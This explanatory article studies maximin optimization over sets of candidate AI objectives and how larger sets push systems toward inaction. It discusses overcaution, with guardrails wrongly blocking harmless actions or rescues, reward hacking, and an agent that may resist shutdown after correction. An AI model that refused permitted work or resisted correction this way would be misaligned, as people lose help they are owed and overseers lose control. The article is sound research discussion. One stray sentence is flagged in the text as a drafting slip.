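# Choosing the set of candidate objectives for a worst-case optimizer, and how conservative it becomes

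## What a set of candidate objectives is and how a worst-case optimizer uses it

An objective is a rule that gives each outcome, or each step of behaviour, a score, with higher scores being better. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a reward function, and economists call it a utility function. An AI system that makes its own plans searches for the behaviour with the highest score, so a mistake in the objective becomes a mistake in what the system does. Objectives for anything people care about are hard to write without mistakes. One way to handle this is to use a worst-case optimizer, which considers several candidate objectives, any of which might be right, and chooses the behaviour whose lowest score among them is highest. Its choice depends heavily on which objectives are in the set.

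### A robot and a desk full of papers

A household robot is tidying a study while its owner is out, and loose papers cover the desk. The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world (where the robot stands, where each paper lies), the robot's available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. The model also needs a convention for how rewards at different times count. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, for instance, add up all later rewards and shrink each by a constant factor for every step of delay. A policy specifies an action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation the robot may meet.

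The papers may be rubbish or may include irreplaceable notes. The candidate set contains the objectives that the system treats as possibly right. Some authors call it the admissible set. Here it has two members, $u_{\text{clear}}$, which rewards an empty desk, and $u_{\text{keep}}$, which heavily penalizes lost notes.

The robot may also hold probabilities over the set. A prior distribution gives them before any evidence, and a posterior distribution gives them afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the update for the case where the evidence is a person's behaviour. They assume that the person picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q}$, where $Q$ is the best total reward still obtainable after that action and $\alpha$ measures confidence in the person's choices. Bayes' theorem then shifts probability towards the reward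 functions that make the observed actions look good. Suppose the robot has often seen its owner throw loose papers away, and its posterior stands at 99% for "clear" and 1% for "keep". The expected totals might look like this, with zero set at leaving the desk alone:

| Policy | Under "clear" | Under "keep" | Average (99% / 1%) | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bin the papers | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | −100 |
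| Stack them neatly | 6 | 4 | 5.98 | 4 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximin rule picks the policy whose lowest value over the candidate set $U$ is highest:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u \in U}\ \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid \pi]$$

where $X$ is the outcome. The robot stacks the papers, because 4 beats 0 and −100. The minimum ranges only over objectives. Ordinary chance, such as a sheet that slips from the gripper, still enters as an average inside the expectation.

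Maximin compares numbers across candidates, so it matters where each candidate's zero is set. Adding 200 to every score under "keep" doesn't change the owner's preferences under that candidate, but the worst scores become 10 for binning, 6 for stacking and 0 for leaving, so the robot bins the papers. Averaging would still rank the policies the same way, because the added constant raises every policy's average by 2. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a starker case, in which one of two actions scores zero under every candidate. Maximin selects that action unless the other beats it under every candidate. A designer therefore has to choose a common zero as well as the list of candidates.

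### Averaging removes the uncertainty from the plan

A robot with a posterior can instead maximize expected utility, weighting each candidate by its probability:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{u \in U} P(u)\, \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid \pi]$$

On the numbers above it bins the papers, and it would do so for any probability of "keep" below about 3.7%.

The robot could have got the same answer with no uncertainty at all. It could first average the two objectives into a single one, $\bar u = \sum_u P(u)\,u$, and then plan as though $\bar u$ were certainly right, because the order of the two averages makes no difference. Ramachandran and Amir prove this for Markov decision processes in a few lines. A policy determines how often, on (discounted) average, the robot visits each state. Write those visit counts as a vector $w(\pi)$ and the rewards of the states as a vector $R$; the value of the policy is then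 $w(\pi)\cdot R$. The counts do not depend on the rewards, so

$$\mathbb{E}[w(\pi)\cdot R] = w(\pi)\cdot \mathbb{E}[R]$$

and the best policy for the expected value is simply the best policy for the mean reward. Two posteriors with the same mean give the same plan, even if one is a near-certainty and the other is a wide spread with a disaster at one end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who had gone to some trouble to compute a posterior, turned down planning in expectation for exactly this reason.

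The result that only the mean counts requires the distribution of outcomes to be the same whichever candidate is right. This condition fails once the robot can learn more before it finishes. If the owner comes home at six and tells the robot what she wants, the robot can stack the papers now and bin them later if they are rubbish. Suppose that late binning is worth the full 10. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 4 = 9.94, against 8.9 for binning at once, so even a robot that averages over the candidates waits. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studies a game with this structure, in which a human communicates the objective only after the AI has begun to act, and the AI maximizes its expected performance over plausible objectives in the meantime.

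### Reasons to refuse the average

The 99% figure depends on a prior and on a model of how the owner's habits reveal her wishes, and a designer may not trust either. As Schwarzer and colleagues point out, the same behaviour usually fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it, so behaviour alone does not show which combination is real. Maximin needs the list of candidate objectives but not their probabilities. The Alignment Forum post *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* treats the uncertainty as "Knightian", the economists' term for uncertainty that a decision maker does not express as a single probability distribution.

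A maximin optimizer can use evidence even without a prior over objectives, as a small example in the post shows. Two objectives each assign 5 to their own favourite outcome and 0 to the other's, and both assign 3 to a compromise. Without evidence, maximin picks the compromise. If the system sees a signal that points to the right objective three times in four, following the signal has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever objective is right, so maximin follows it. The system still needs to know how reliable the signal is under each objective, which can also be a guess.

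A designer may also worry about one candidate under which some action is a catastrophe. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that she expects to encounter grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava. No lava appeared in training, so rewards with a bonus for lava and rewards with a huge penalty for it would have produced the same training behaviour, and the posterior contains both. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the two cancel in the mean, and a robot that plans on the mean has no reason to avoid the lava. Their robot planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior, and it reliably avoided the lava in the simpler versions of the task. Because the experiment compared it with a robot that took the engineer's reward literally, the results do not show how much of the gain came from the worst-case rule and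 how much from having a posterior at all.

Sometimes the objectives belong to different people, and maximizing their average can sacrifice one person's objective for another's even if nobody has made an error. This can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training language models. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to score well on that reward model. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built a data set in which 80% of the simulated raters liked positive film reviews and 20% liked short ones. A language model trained on one pooled reward wrote positive reviews and ignored length. When they kept a separate reward for each group and maximized the smaller of the two groups' values, the model wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

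### The expected-utility reply

According to the economist John Harsanyi, who cites the statistician Abraham Wald among its sources, maximin was the prevailing answer to decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. It then lost ground to expected utility, and *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) explains why with an example. You live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that you can take only by flying there. The worst outcome of choosing New York is a poor job, and the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin selects the New York job however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street. Harsanyi objects that maximin makes behaviour depend entirely on very unlikely contingencies,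 whatever probability you give them.

In the robot's desk example, too, maximin would still have the robot stack the papers if the probability of "keep" fell from 1% to one in a billion. A candidate that the designers included only out of caution counts as much as one they almost believe. Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but he argues that this happens only when those choices are about as good as the ones that maximize expected utility.

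*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, an essay on AI alignment, challenges the use of the minimum. Anyone who favours it presumably has a reason, and that reason can be included in the average as a number. If losing the notes would be a disaster, the designer can enter −10,000 in the table instead of −100. At a probability of 1%, the average for binning then falls to about −90, so the robot that averages also stacks the papers. The essay adds that a hard minimum discards what designers know about trade-offs. When the worst-scoring candidate already scores badly, the system will give up any amount of value under the others for a tiny chance of improving that score.

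This seems to me-too much of the catastrophe argument to be an easy win for either rule.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

That answers much of the worry about catastrophe, provided the designers know roughly how bad and how likely the disaster is, but in the lava example they know neither. A comment on the essay raises another case, in which an opponent chooses the facts. If an enemy has placed landmines where they will do most harm, the worst possible arrangement is also the most likely one. A strong optimizer can have a similar effect even though a robot's owner is not an enemy, because it steers toward the places where a learned reward is mistakenly high.

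Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write the average and the minimum as two ends of one formula. An imaginary adversary may shift probability towards low rewards but pays for each departure from the system's own beliefs, at a price $\beta$. The uncertain reward $r$ then has the effective value

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

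As $\beta$ grows without limit this becomes the mean, and as $\beta$ falls to zero it becomes the minimum. In the desk example, binning is worth about 8.0 at $\beta = 100$, still ahead of stacking at 5.98, but about −14.7 at $\beta = 20$. Probabilities matter at every $\beta$ above zero. At the zero limit, as Hahami and colleagues note, the worst-case rule discards everything about the distribution except its minimum, and Harsanyi's objection applies fully only there. The intermediate rules need a starting distribution, so they don't help a designer who has none.

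### Uncertain sets and plural sets

So far "keep" and "clear" have been two guesses about what one owner wants. They form an uncertain set, in which one member is right but nobody knows which. Suppose instead that two people share the study, and one wants the desk clear while the other wants the papers kept. The table and the formula can stay the same, but the set is now plural, meaning that every member counts because each is somebody's objective.

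One honest answer from a sole owner reduces the uncertain set to a single objective, but the plural set still has two after both flatmates answer honestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such differences between people as part of the target rather than noise to average away. A single person can be in a similar position. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* distinguishes someone who does not know which of two options is better from someone torn between aims that cannot be traded off.

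The weights also now represent how much each person matters, instead of how probable each objective is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each person's utility is linear in the same features, a weighted sum of the utilities is also a utility linear in those features. The algebra is the same as for the mean reward. The plane-crash objection does not apply here, because it depends on the worst case being improbable, and the flatmates are all real people. Harsanyi has a different objection for this case. If two patients have pneumonia and there is only one dose of antibiotic, giving priority to the worst-off means treating the patient who is also dying of cancer, who would gain a few months of life, instead of the one who would return to health.

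Rawls's theory of justice, the target of that example, treats a set of different people's interests as a set of possibilities for one person. Rawls asks which institutions people would choose if they did not know who in society they were going to be. Each person's interests are then one possibility for the chooser, and applying maximin to those possibilities gives priority to the worst-off. Treating the two kinds of set alike is a substantive moral assumption, and a designer who applies the same formula to both makes it without argument.

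For an uncertain set, maximin guarantees that the chosen policy scores at least the maximin value under the right objective, but only if that objective is in the set. For the robot that stacks, this value is 4. For a plural set, the system ignores the interests of anyone whose objective is left out. Designers therefore still have to judge what is plausible or who matters when they choose the set, even though they don't assign probabilities.

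A cautious designer might want a long list of candidates, but adding one can only lower an action's worst-case score or leave it unchanged. If the designer adds a third candidate, under which the owner has laid the papers out in an order that stacking would ruin, the robot leaves the desk alone. The designer therefore has to answer two separate questions, which candidates belong in the set and how its size changes the robot's behaviour.

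## Why enlarging the set favours inaction or the status quo

The best guarantee available with a candidate set $U$ is $V(U)$, the highest worst-case score that any policy reaches. Adding candidates to $U$ never raises any policy's worst-case score, so if $U'$ is the larger set, then $V(U')\le V(U)$.

Enlarging the set need not favour inaction, since the guaranteed score of shutting down could fall as fast as that of any other policy. But shutting down guarantees 0, whatever the set contains, if the designer shifts each candidate so that the status quo, here what would happen if the system shut down at once, scores 0. (Other choices of zero are possible and change the results.) The system then has a positive reason to act only if some policy scores above 0 under every candidate. Adding candidates can't raise any policy's guaranteed score, so once inaction is optimal, it stays optimal however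 much the set grows.

A policy that helps under some candidate objectives and changes nothing under the others has a worst-case score of 0, the same as shutting down. If shutting down is optimal under plain maximin, so is that policy. A designer who wants the optimizer to choose the policy that helps has to add a tie-breaking rule.

### When doing nothing is optimal

There is an exact condition for inaction to be optimal. Take a finite list of candidates $u_1,\dots,u_n$, and write $v_i(\pi)$ for the expected score of policy $\pi$ under $u_i$, with the status quo at 0. Let the system also use lotteries, in which it draws a policy at random, so that a lottery's score under each candidate is the average of the scores of its policies. Then doing nothing is a maximin choice exactly when there are weights $w_i\ge 0$, adding up to 1, with

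$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(\pi)\le 0 \quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

In words, some weighted average of the candidates makes doing nothing optimal.

If such weights exist, every policy has a worst score of at most 0, because the smallest of several numbers is never above their weighted average.

For the other direction, each policy or lottery gives an attainable point $(v_1(\pi),\dots,v_n(\pi))$. The set of attainable points is convex because it includes lotteries. If doing nothing is optimal, no attainable point lies in the region $P$ where every coordinate is positive. $P$ is also convex, and a hyperplane separates any two convex sets that do not meet, so there is a nonzero vector $w$ with $w\cdot a\le w\cdot p$ for every attainable point $a$ and every $p$ in $P$. No $w_i$ can be negative, because a large enough $p_i$ would then break the inequality. Letting $p$ shrink to the origin gives $w\cdot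 a\le 0$ for every attainable $a$, and dividing $w$ by the sum of its entries gives weights that sum to 1.

This is a special case of the minimax theorem, which equates the best guarantee with the lowest value that an opponent can force by choosing the weights:

$$\max_\pi \min_i v_i(\pi)=\min_w\max_\pi\sum_i w_i v_i(\pi)$$

Infinite sets need an extra technical condition. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) uses a generalized minimax theorem to prove a related result for Markov decision processes. The value of the best policy equals the value of a problem in which an adversary picks the reward, and this policy is also optimal for the adversary's chosen reward.

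Enlarging the set keeps every weighted average of the old candidates, since the new ones can be given zero weight, and adds averages that include the new ones. If any weighted average favours inaction, no action can guarantee a positive gain.

In the robot's desk example, stacking scores 6 under "clear" and 4 under "keep", so with only those two in the set, every average of them favours stacking over leaving the papers. This changes if the set also includes "order", the third candidate from the previous section, and binning scores −100 under it and stacking −8. An equal mix of "clear" and "order" then gives −45 for binning and −1 for stacking, both worse than leaving the papers, so the robot does nothing.

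The maximin robot leaves the papers no matter how improbable "order" is, whereas a robot that maximized expected utility would leave them only if it gave "order" a probability of at least one third. The weights in the theorem are therefore not beliefs. A designer can check an inactive system by finding the weights that make inaction optimal and asking whether anyone would hold them as beliefs.

### A candidate and its opposite

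The Alignment Forum post on minimax and reduced impact proposes setting the zero point at the status quo as a safety measure. Each utility function in the AI's set is shifted so that the expected result of shutting down scores 0. The AI then acts only if expected utility is at least 0 under every function in the set. If the right function is in the set, the AI is at worst useless by that function's standard.

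The guarantee concerns expected outcomes given what the AI has observed, so the AI needs all the relevant information its designers have. Otherwise, a plan that looks harmless given the AI's information may look harmful given theirs. The designers must also estimate how the status quo would turn out, including what people would go on to build without the AI.

The post's extreme case is a set that contains both $v$ and $-v$. A policy that changes the expected value of $v$ by $x$ scores $x$ under $v$ and $-x$ under $-v$, so its worst score is $-|x|$ and no policy beats shutting down. Policies that leave $v$ unchanged on average tie with shutting down unless another candidate rules them out. In the theorem's terms, equal weights on $v$ and $-v$ give an objective that is zero everywhere, so every policy, including inaction, is optimal for it.

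To get some use out of such a system, the post suggests adding a small multiple of a favoured objective $u$ and maximizing

$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[u]+\min_{v}\mathbb{E}[v]$$

If $u$ is also set to 0 for the status quo, shutting down scores 0 on this sum. The chosen policy scores at least 0, so no candidate can lose more than $\epsilon$ times the expected gain in $u$. But the change creates a problem for correction if the AI lowers some candidates' values in pursuit of $u$ and then learns that $u$ was wrong. Its best next step may then be to repair the lowest of those values instead of shutting down, which the post calls potentially quite dangerous.

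Would a real set contain opposites? A designer who is unsure whether some feature is good or bad may well include both signs, and a set that allows every assignment of rewards between two limits automatically contains a mirror image of each member. Turner proves what he calls a no-free-lunch theorem for such sets. He measures the proportional regret of a policy, the share of the attainable range that it loses:

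$$\text{PropRegret}(\pi\mid R)=\frac{V_R^{\text{best}}-V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^{\text{best}}-V_R^{\text{worst}}}$$

The best policy for $R$ has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. Reversing the reward swaps best and worst, so a policy with regret $p$ under $R$ has regret $1-p$ under $-R$. Either $p$ or $1-p$ is at least one half, so if the set contains both a reward and its reversal, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least one half, unless all policies are equally good. This holds even if the reversed reward is rescaled or shifted.

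Turner illustrates the theorem with two states, each of which is the only rewarded state under one of two candidates. The best policy in terms of regret alternates between them and collects half the attainable reward in the long run under each candidate. Staying in one state forever would collect nothing under the candidate that rewards the other state. Maximin with the status quo scored as zero favours staying if the status quo is to stay in the first state. Alternating then scores −½ under the candidate that rewards that state and +½ under the other, while staying scores 0 under both. The large set makes a good guarantee impossible in either case, but the system stays put because the status quo is scored as zero.

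*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the same mirror argument to a learning agent whose observed reward may be wrong. If the designer allows every true reward and every form of corruption, then every possible world has a counterpart with the reversed true reward and exactly the same observations. The agent can't tell the two apart from experience, so no agent's worst-case regret is less than half the maximum. In the paper's example, a house robot gets full reward in the shower, perhaps because the water has short-circuited its sensor. It could bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the cake reward is faulty. The paper's positive results all restrict the set by assuming that some states are known to be free of corruption and that the number of corrupt states among the others is limited.

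A worst-case optimizer can still have reason to act if the set contains no pair of opposite objectives. If every candidate must correlate positively with the same proxy reward, $v$ and $-v$ cannot both qualify. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies with a max-min rule and reports better worst-case performance and stability than earlier methods in several environments.

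Turner also shows that the half-loss bound depends on the agent never finding out the right reward. Suppose a supervisor can give the agent the right policy after $t$ steps, and until then the agent stays where it can return to its starting state within $k$ steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$, its proportional regret is at most $1-\gamma^{t+k}$ under every reward function. At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is about 10% for $t+k=10$ and 63% for $t+k=100$. The agent doesn't have to stand still, because the condition allows any reversible activity. The bound doesn't apply when the agent has to make an irreversible choice before it receives the right policy.

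### How quickly agreement disappears

A large set can block action even without the extreme case of opposite objectives. Suppose an action beats the status quo under each candidate with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it beats the status quo under all $n$ candidates is then $0.9^n$, which is about 0.35 for 10 candidates, 0.12 for 20 and 0.005 for 50.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the action always passed or failed under all candidates together, the probability that it passes under every one would stay at 0.9 for any $n$. If it failed under each of 10 candidates in a different tenth of cases, that probability would be zero. In an intermediate case, the candidates' results are identical half the time and independent the other half. The probability is then 0.51 for 20 candidates and 0.45 for 50, with almost no further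 decline. Fifty minor variations on one reward function are therefore much less restrictive than twenty candidates that reward different things.

A capable planner also has many actions to choose from. If the options were also independent, and each had a 0.005 probability of passing 50 candidates, about five out of 1,000 would pass. But with 200 candidates, each option's probability of passing drops below one in a billion. Options are also rarely independent, because a candidate that rules out one way of touching the papers probably rules out most of the others.

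*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) analyses a similar trade-off for a group of $k$ generative models, some of which may be unsafe. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability of that answer under each model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. If it rejects $R$ answers in a row, it abstains. The chance that it gives an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. The chance that it abstains is $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ measures how much the models' answers overlap. With ten rounds, the algorithm abstains on about one prompt in a thousand when the overlap is 0.5, and on 90% of prompts when the overlap is 0.01.

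When $s=1$, $Z$ adds up the lowest probability that any model gives to each answer, so adding a model can only shrink it, just as adding an objective can only lower a guarantee. As Kalai and colleagues note, a single hostile model can then force abstention. Raising $s$ makes this harder. The same relaxation would work for objectives. If an action is allowed to fail up to two of 20 independent candidates, its chance of passing rises from 12% to 68%, but the right objective may be one of the two it fails. Kalai and colleagues also warn that the output distributions of even harmless language models may overlap very little, so frequent abstention does not show that anything is wrong with the answers.

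*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of set size in a simulation. Its candidates are theories about how the world works instead of objectives, but the veto works the same way. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no weights, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a fixed threshold sets off an explosion that ends the episode. Before each step, a guardrail blocks any action for which at least one theory in the current set predicts too high a chance of an explosion. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how improbable a theory can be relative to the likelier ones and still belong to the set.

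Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was near 0, which gives a large set. Explosions and reward were both rare, even when the experimenters tolerated a higher predicted risk. When $\alpha$ was near 1, the guardrail blocked little and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse, so in this small world there was no clear range of $\alpha$ where the worst-case rule beat averaging. Bengio and colleagues list excess caution as an open problem, because some simple theory may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that a harmless action does harm.

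### What counts as conservative

Let $u^*$ be the right objective, $\pi_0$ a reference policy such as shutting down, and $\pi_U$ the policy that the system chooses from the set $U$. The value it forgoes is

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[u^*\mid\pi]-\mathbb{E}[u^*\mid\pi_U]$$

The choice is conservative if this number is positive and $\pi_U$ is closer to $\pi_0$ than the best policy is, measured for example by how often two policies would act alike. The second condition is needed because a robot that bins irreplaceable notes also forgoes value, but isn't being conservative. If "clear" is right, stacking the papers forgoes 4 and leaving them forgoes 10. If "keep" is right, stacking forgoes nothing. Whether a choice was conservative therefore depends on which objective is right, and the system doesn't have that information when it chooses.

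People use the word "conservative" for several different behaviours. A robot in a room with loose papers is inactive if it stands still. If it shuts the window to stop a draught from scattering the papers, it is preserving the status quo, which requires it to act. If it does whatever its owner usually does with the papers, it is imitating her, and if it stacks them, it has found a compromise.

Preserving the status quo can require action, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In their experiments, the agent's reward includes a penalty proportional to how far the world has moved from a baseline. In one small grid world, an agent walks to a goal past a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three penalties they tested led the agent to take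 the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change.

That behaviour disappeared when the penalty was based on differences from what would have happened without the agent, but another appeared. In a second world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With some penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent and saving it therefore counted as a difference.

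In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealized agent that ends up imitating a mentor. The agent ranks its models of the world, which include predictions of reward, by probability. It keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ gives a larger set, and it maximizes the lowest expected reward among them. Because such an agent would rarely explore, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can choose actions for it. The agent hands over control when the mentor's expected reward, under a model sampled from the agent's beliefs, exceeds the agent's own worst-case expected reward by a random margin.

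They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it handing control to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove, under an assumption about the class of models, that as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever does something the mentor would never do falls to zero. So a larger set here keeps the agent to actions the mentor might take, but the agent can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among them. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

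Many training methods keep a system near a reference policy by penalizing departures from it, without mentioning worst cases. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that such a penalty is equivalent to protection against an adversary who may alter the reward within a particular set. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Under a KL penalty, no alteration in the set lowers the reference policy's expected reward, and a stronger penalty corresponds to a larger set. The reference policy is therefore exempt from the worst case, like a status quo that scores 0 under every candidate objective, and the system moves towards the reference policy as the set grows.

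### When a larger set leads to action

The argument for inaction can fail at several points, one of which is where each candidate's scale puts zero. Suppose a candidate treats loose paper as a fire hazard and scores leaving it at −500, stacking it at −450 and binning it at −400. If these scores are left unshifted, this candidate gives every policy its lowest score, and the robot bins the papers, including the notes. The guarantee necessarily falls from 4 to −400, but the behaviour moves away from the status quo. Adding 500 to each of the hazard candidate's scores puts leaving at 0, stacking at 50 and binning at 100, and the robot goes back to stacking.

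Even when inaction scores zero under every candidate, enlarging the set can push the system further from the status quo. Suppose a light tidy of the study gains 3 under one candidate and 0.1 under another, while rebuilding the study gains 1 under both. With only the first candidate, the robot tidies. With both, it rebuilds, because maximin selects the action with the largest worst-case gain, and that may be a large intervention. Once inaction is optimal, however, it stays optimal as more candidates are added.

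Designers can also decide whether improvements count. *Be Considerate* (2021) rewards an agent for the lowest future return others might get, over all the value functions it treats as possible. This can encourage the agent to help others, because raising that minimum increases its reward. A variant meant only to prevent harm replaces each $V(s')$, the value of the new state $s'$, with $\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Losses still reduce the agent's reward, but gains above the starting level don't increase it. The best plan may still include some harm, with just enough good to offset it.

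A lottery over actions can guarantee a better expected score than any single action. Suppose action A scores 10 under one candidate and −4 under the other, and action B does the reverse. Each has a worst score of −4, so a system restricted to single actions shuts down. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected score of 3 under both candidates, so shutting down is no longer optimal. This is why the theorem needs lotteries. The guarantee applies only before the toss, because whichever action is chosen still scores −4 under one candidate. If the system can divide its effort between A and B or repeat the choice many times, the average score it actually gets can be close to 3 under both candidates.

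Doing nothing may also be unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues consider a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so a penalty measured against that outcome does not discourage the agent from spilling the passenger's coffee, which the crash would have spilled anyway. Maximin with a crash as its zero point has the same weakness, because it treats any outcome slightly better than a crash as an improvement. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is hard to define such a baseline for every task.

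### The trolley objection

Setting a harmful status quo to 0 hides the harm. It also changes how much is lost by including a mistaken candidate, and a proposal by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio depends on that loss being small. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he suggests that an AI keep track of all plausible hypotheses about the world and about what counts as harm, and reject any action that at least one of them predicts will cause major harm. If the correct hypothesis is among them, any action that isn't rejected is safe.

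He argues that a missing hypothesis is a serious danger, since it may be the one that would have predicted a catastrophe. He calls a wrong extra hypothesis "not too worrisome", because it can only make the AI reject something harmless. On this view, a designer in doubt should always enlarge the set.

One reader of the essay objected that inaction can do harm too. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody pulls a lever that diverts it to a track where it kills one. An AI under this rule never pulls the lever, because every hypothesis predicts that pulling it kills someone. If the rule also applied to inaction, it would exclude both options and leave the AI with no permitted choice. The reader considered comparing the world with and without the intervention. But if the AI must be sure that acting is better, any uncertainty about which option does more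 harm keeps it inactive, even when acting clearly does less harm on average. People then die when an extra hypothesis wrongly blocks a rescue, so the case for enlarging the set whenever in doubt no longer holds.

Another reader replied that it is acceptable for an AI to be unfit to take charge of a burning aeroplane. Early systems could invent technology and help to design safer successors, tasks where refusing does little harm and nobody has to decide within seconds. The reader added that people judge a harm they caused more severely than one they failed to prevent, and that an AI that did the same would be easier to control than one that set out to fix every injustice it noticed.

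This is a good reply when a refusal passes the decision to a competent person who has time to act. It does not cover an AI that already runs many things, as was acknowledged in the exchange, because there may be nobody ready to take over. The second reader also objected that if the AI keeps refusing, its programmers may gradually reduce its caution until it does something useful, by which time the set may contain only the most likely hypotheses.

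Bengio has since extended the design from prediction to action. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, he argues that developers can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be technically solid in practice, or ready in time. An agent's designers also have to specify what happens after a refusal, because stopping in the middle of a task can itself do harm.

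## Maximin value, minimax regret and comparison with a baseline

Scoring the status quo at zero under every candidate guarantees inaction a score of zero, which no risky policy can match in its worst case. This baseline is part of the decision rule, which a designer could change while keeping the same candidates. A worst-case optimizer's conservatism therefore comes partly from its candidate set and partly from how it compares policies. Running several rules on the same set helps separate the two effects.

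### Three rules on one table

Write $u(\pi)$ for the expected score of policy $\pi$ under candidate $u$. Maximin value is the familiar maximin rule, applied to these scores as they stand. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best policy for the same candidate:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{u\in U}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}u(\pi')-u(\pi)\Big]$$

The quantity in brackets is the policy's regret under $u$, the price of not having known that $u$ was right. A baseline-relative rule instead compares each policy with one fixed fallback $\pi_0$, such as the status quo:

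$$\max_\pi\ \min_{u\in U}\ \big[u(\pi)-u(\pi_0)\big]$$

Suppose a transport agency's planning system can leave the bus timetable alone (S), redraw it completely (B) or make a compromise set of changes (C). It has three candidate objectives. One of them, $u_2$, mainly penalizes bus noise, so all its scores are negative.

| Action | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Lowest score | Largest regret | Smallest gain over S |
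| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S (status quo) | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 | 10 | 0 |
| B (bold) | 10 | −7 | 8 | −7 | 2 | −1 |
| C (compromise) | 4 | −5 | −1 | −5 | 9 | −1 |

If the system has to choose a single action, maximin value picks C, minimax regret picks B and the baseline-relative rule picks S.

Every action gets its lowest score from $u_2$, so maximin value maximizes $u_2$ and ignores differences of up to 10 points under the other candidates. The regret rule gives $u_2$ little influence, because the three actions differ by only 2 points under it. Under the baseline-relative rule, B fails because it scores one point below the baseline S under $u_2$, and C fails because it scores one point below S under $u_3$. S can't fail, because it is compared with itself.

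Removing $u_3$ from the set changes only the baseline-relative choice. The system then picks C, which gains 4 and 1 over the status quo. In this table, the system therefore chooses inaction only when the set includes $u_3$, gains are measured against the baseline, and it must pick a single action. If it may choose at random, taking B with probability $p$ and C otherwise, its expected gains over S are $4+6p$, $1-2p$ and $9p-1$. The last two are equal at $p=2/11$, where the smallest gain is $7/11$. No lottery guarantees more, because averaging the gains under $u_2$ and $u_3$ with weights $9/11$ and $2/11$ gives $7/11$ for both B and C, and 0 for S.

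Lotteries also help under the regret rule, though less. Choosing B with probability $9/11$ and C otherwise lowers the largest expected regret from 2 to about 1.64. C alone remains the best choice under maximin value, because giving any probability to B or S lowers the score under $u_2$.

### Where to put the zero

All three rules are versions of one formula:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{u\in U}\ \big[u(\pi)-c_u\big]$$

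For maximin value, $c_u$ is zero. For minimax regret, it is the best score any policy gets under $u$, and for the baseline-relative rule, it is the fallback's score.

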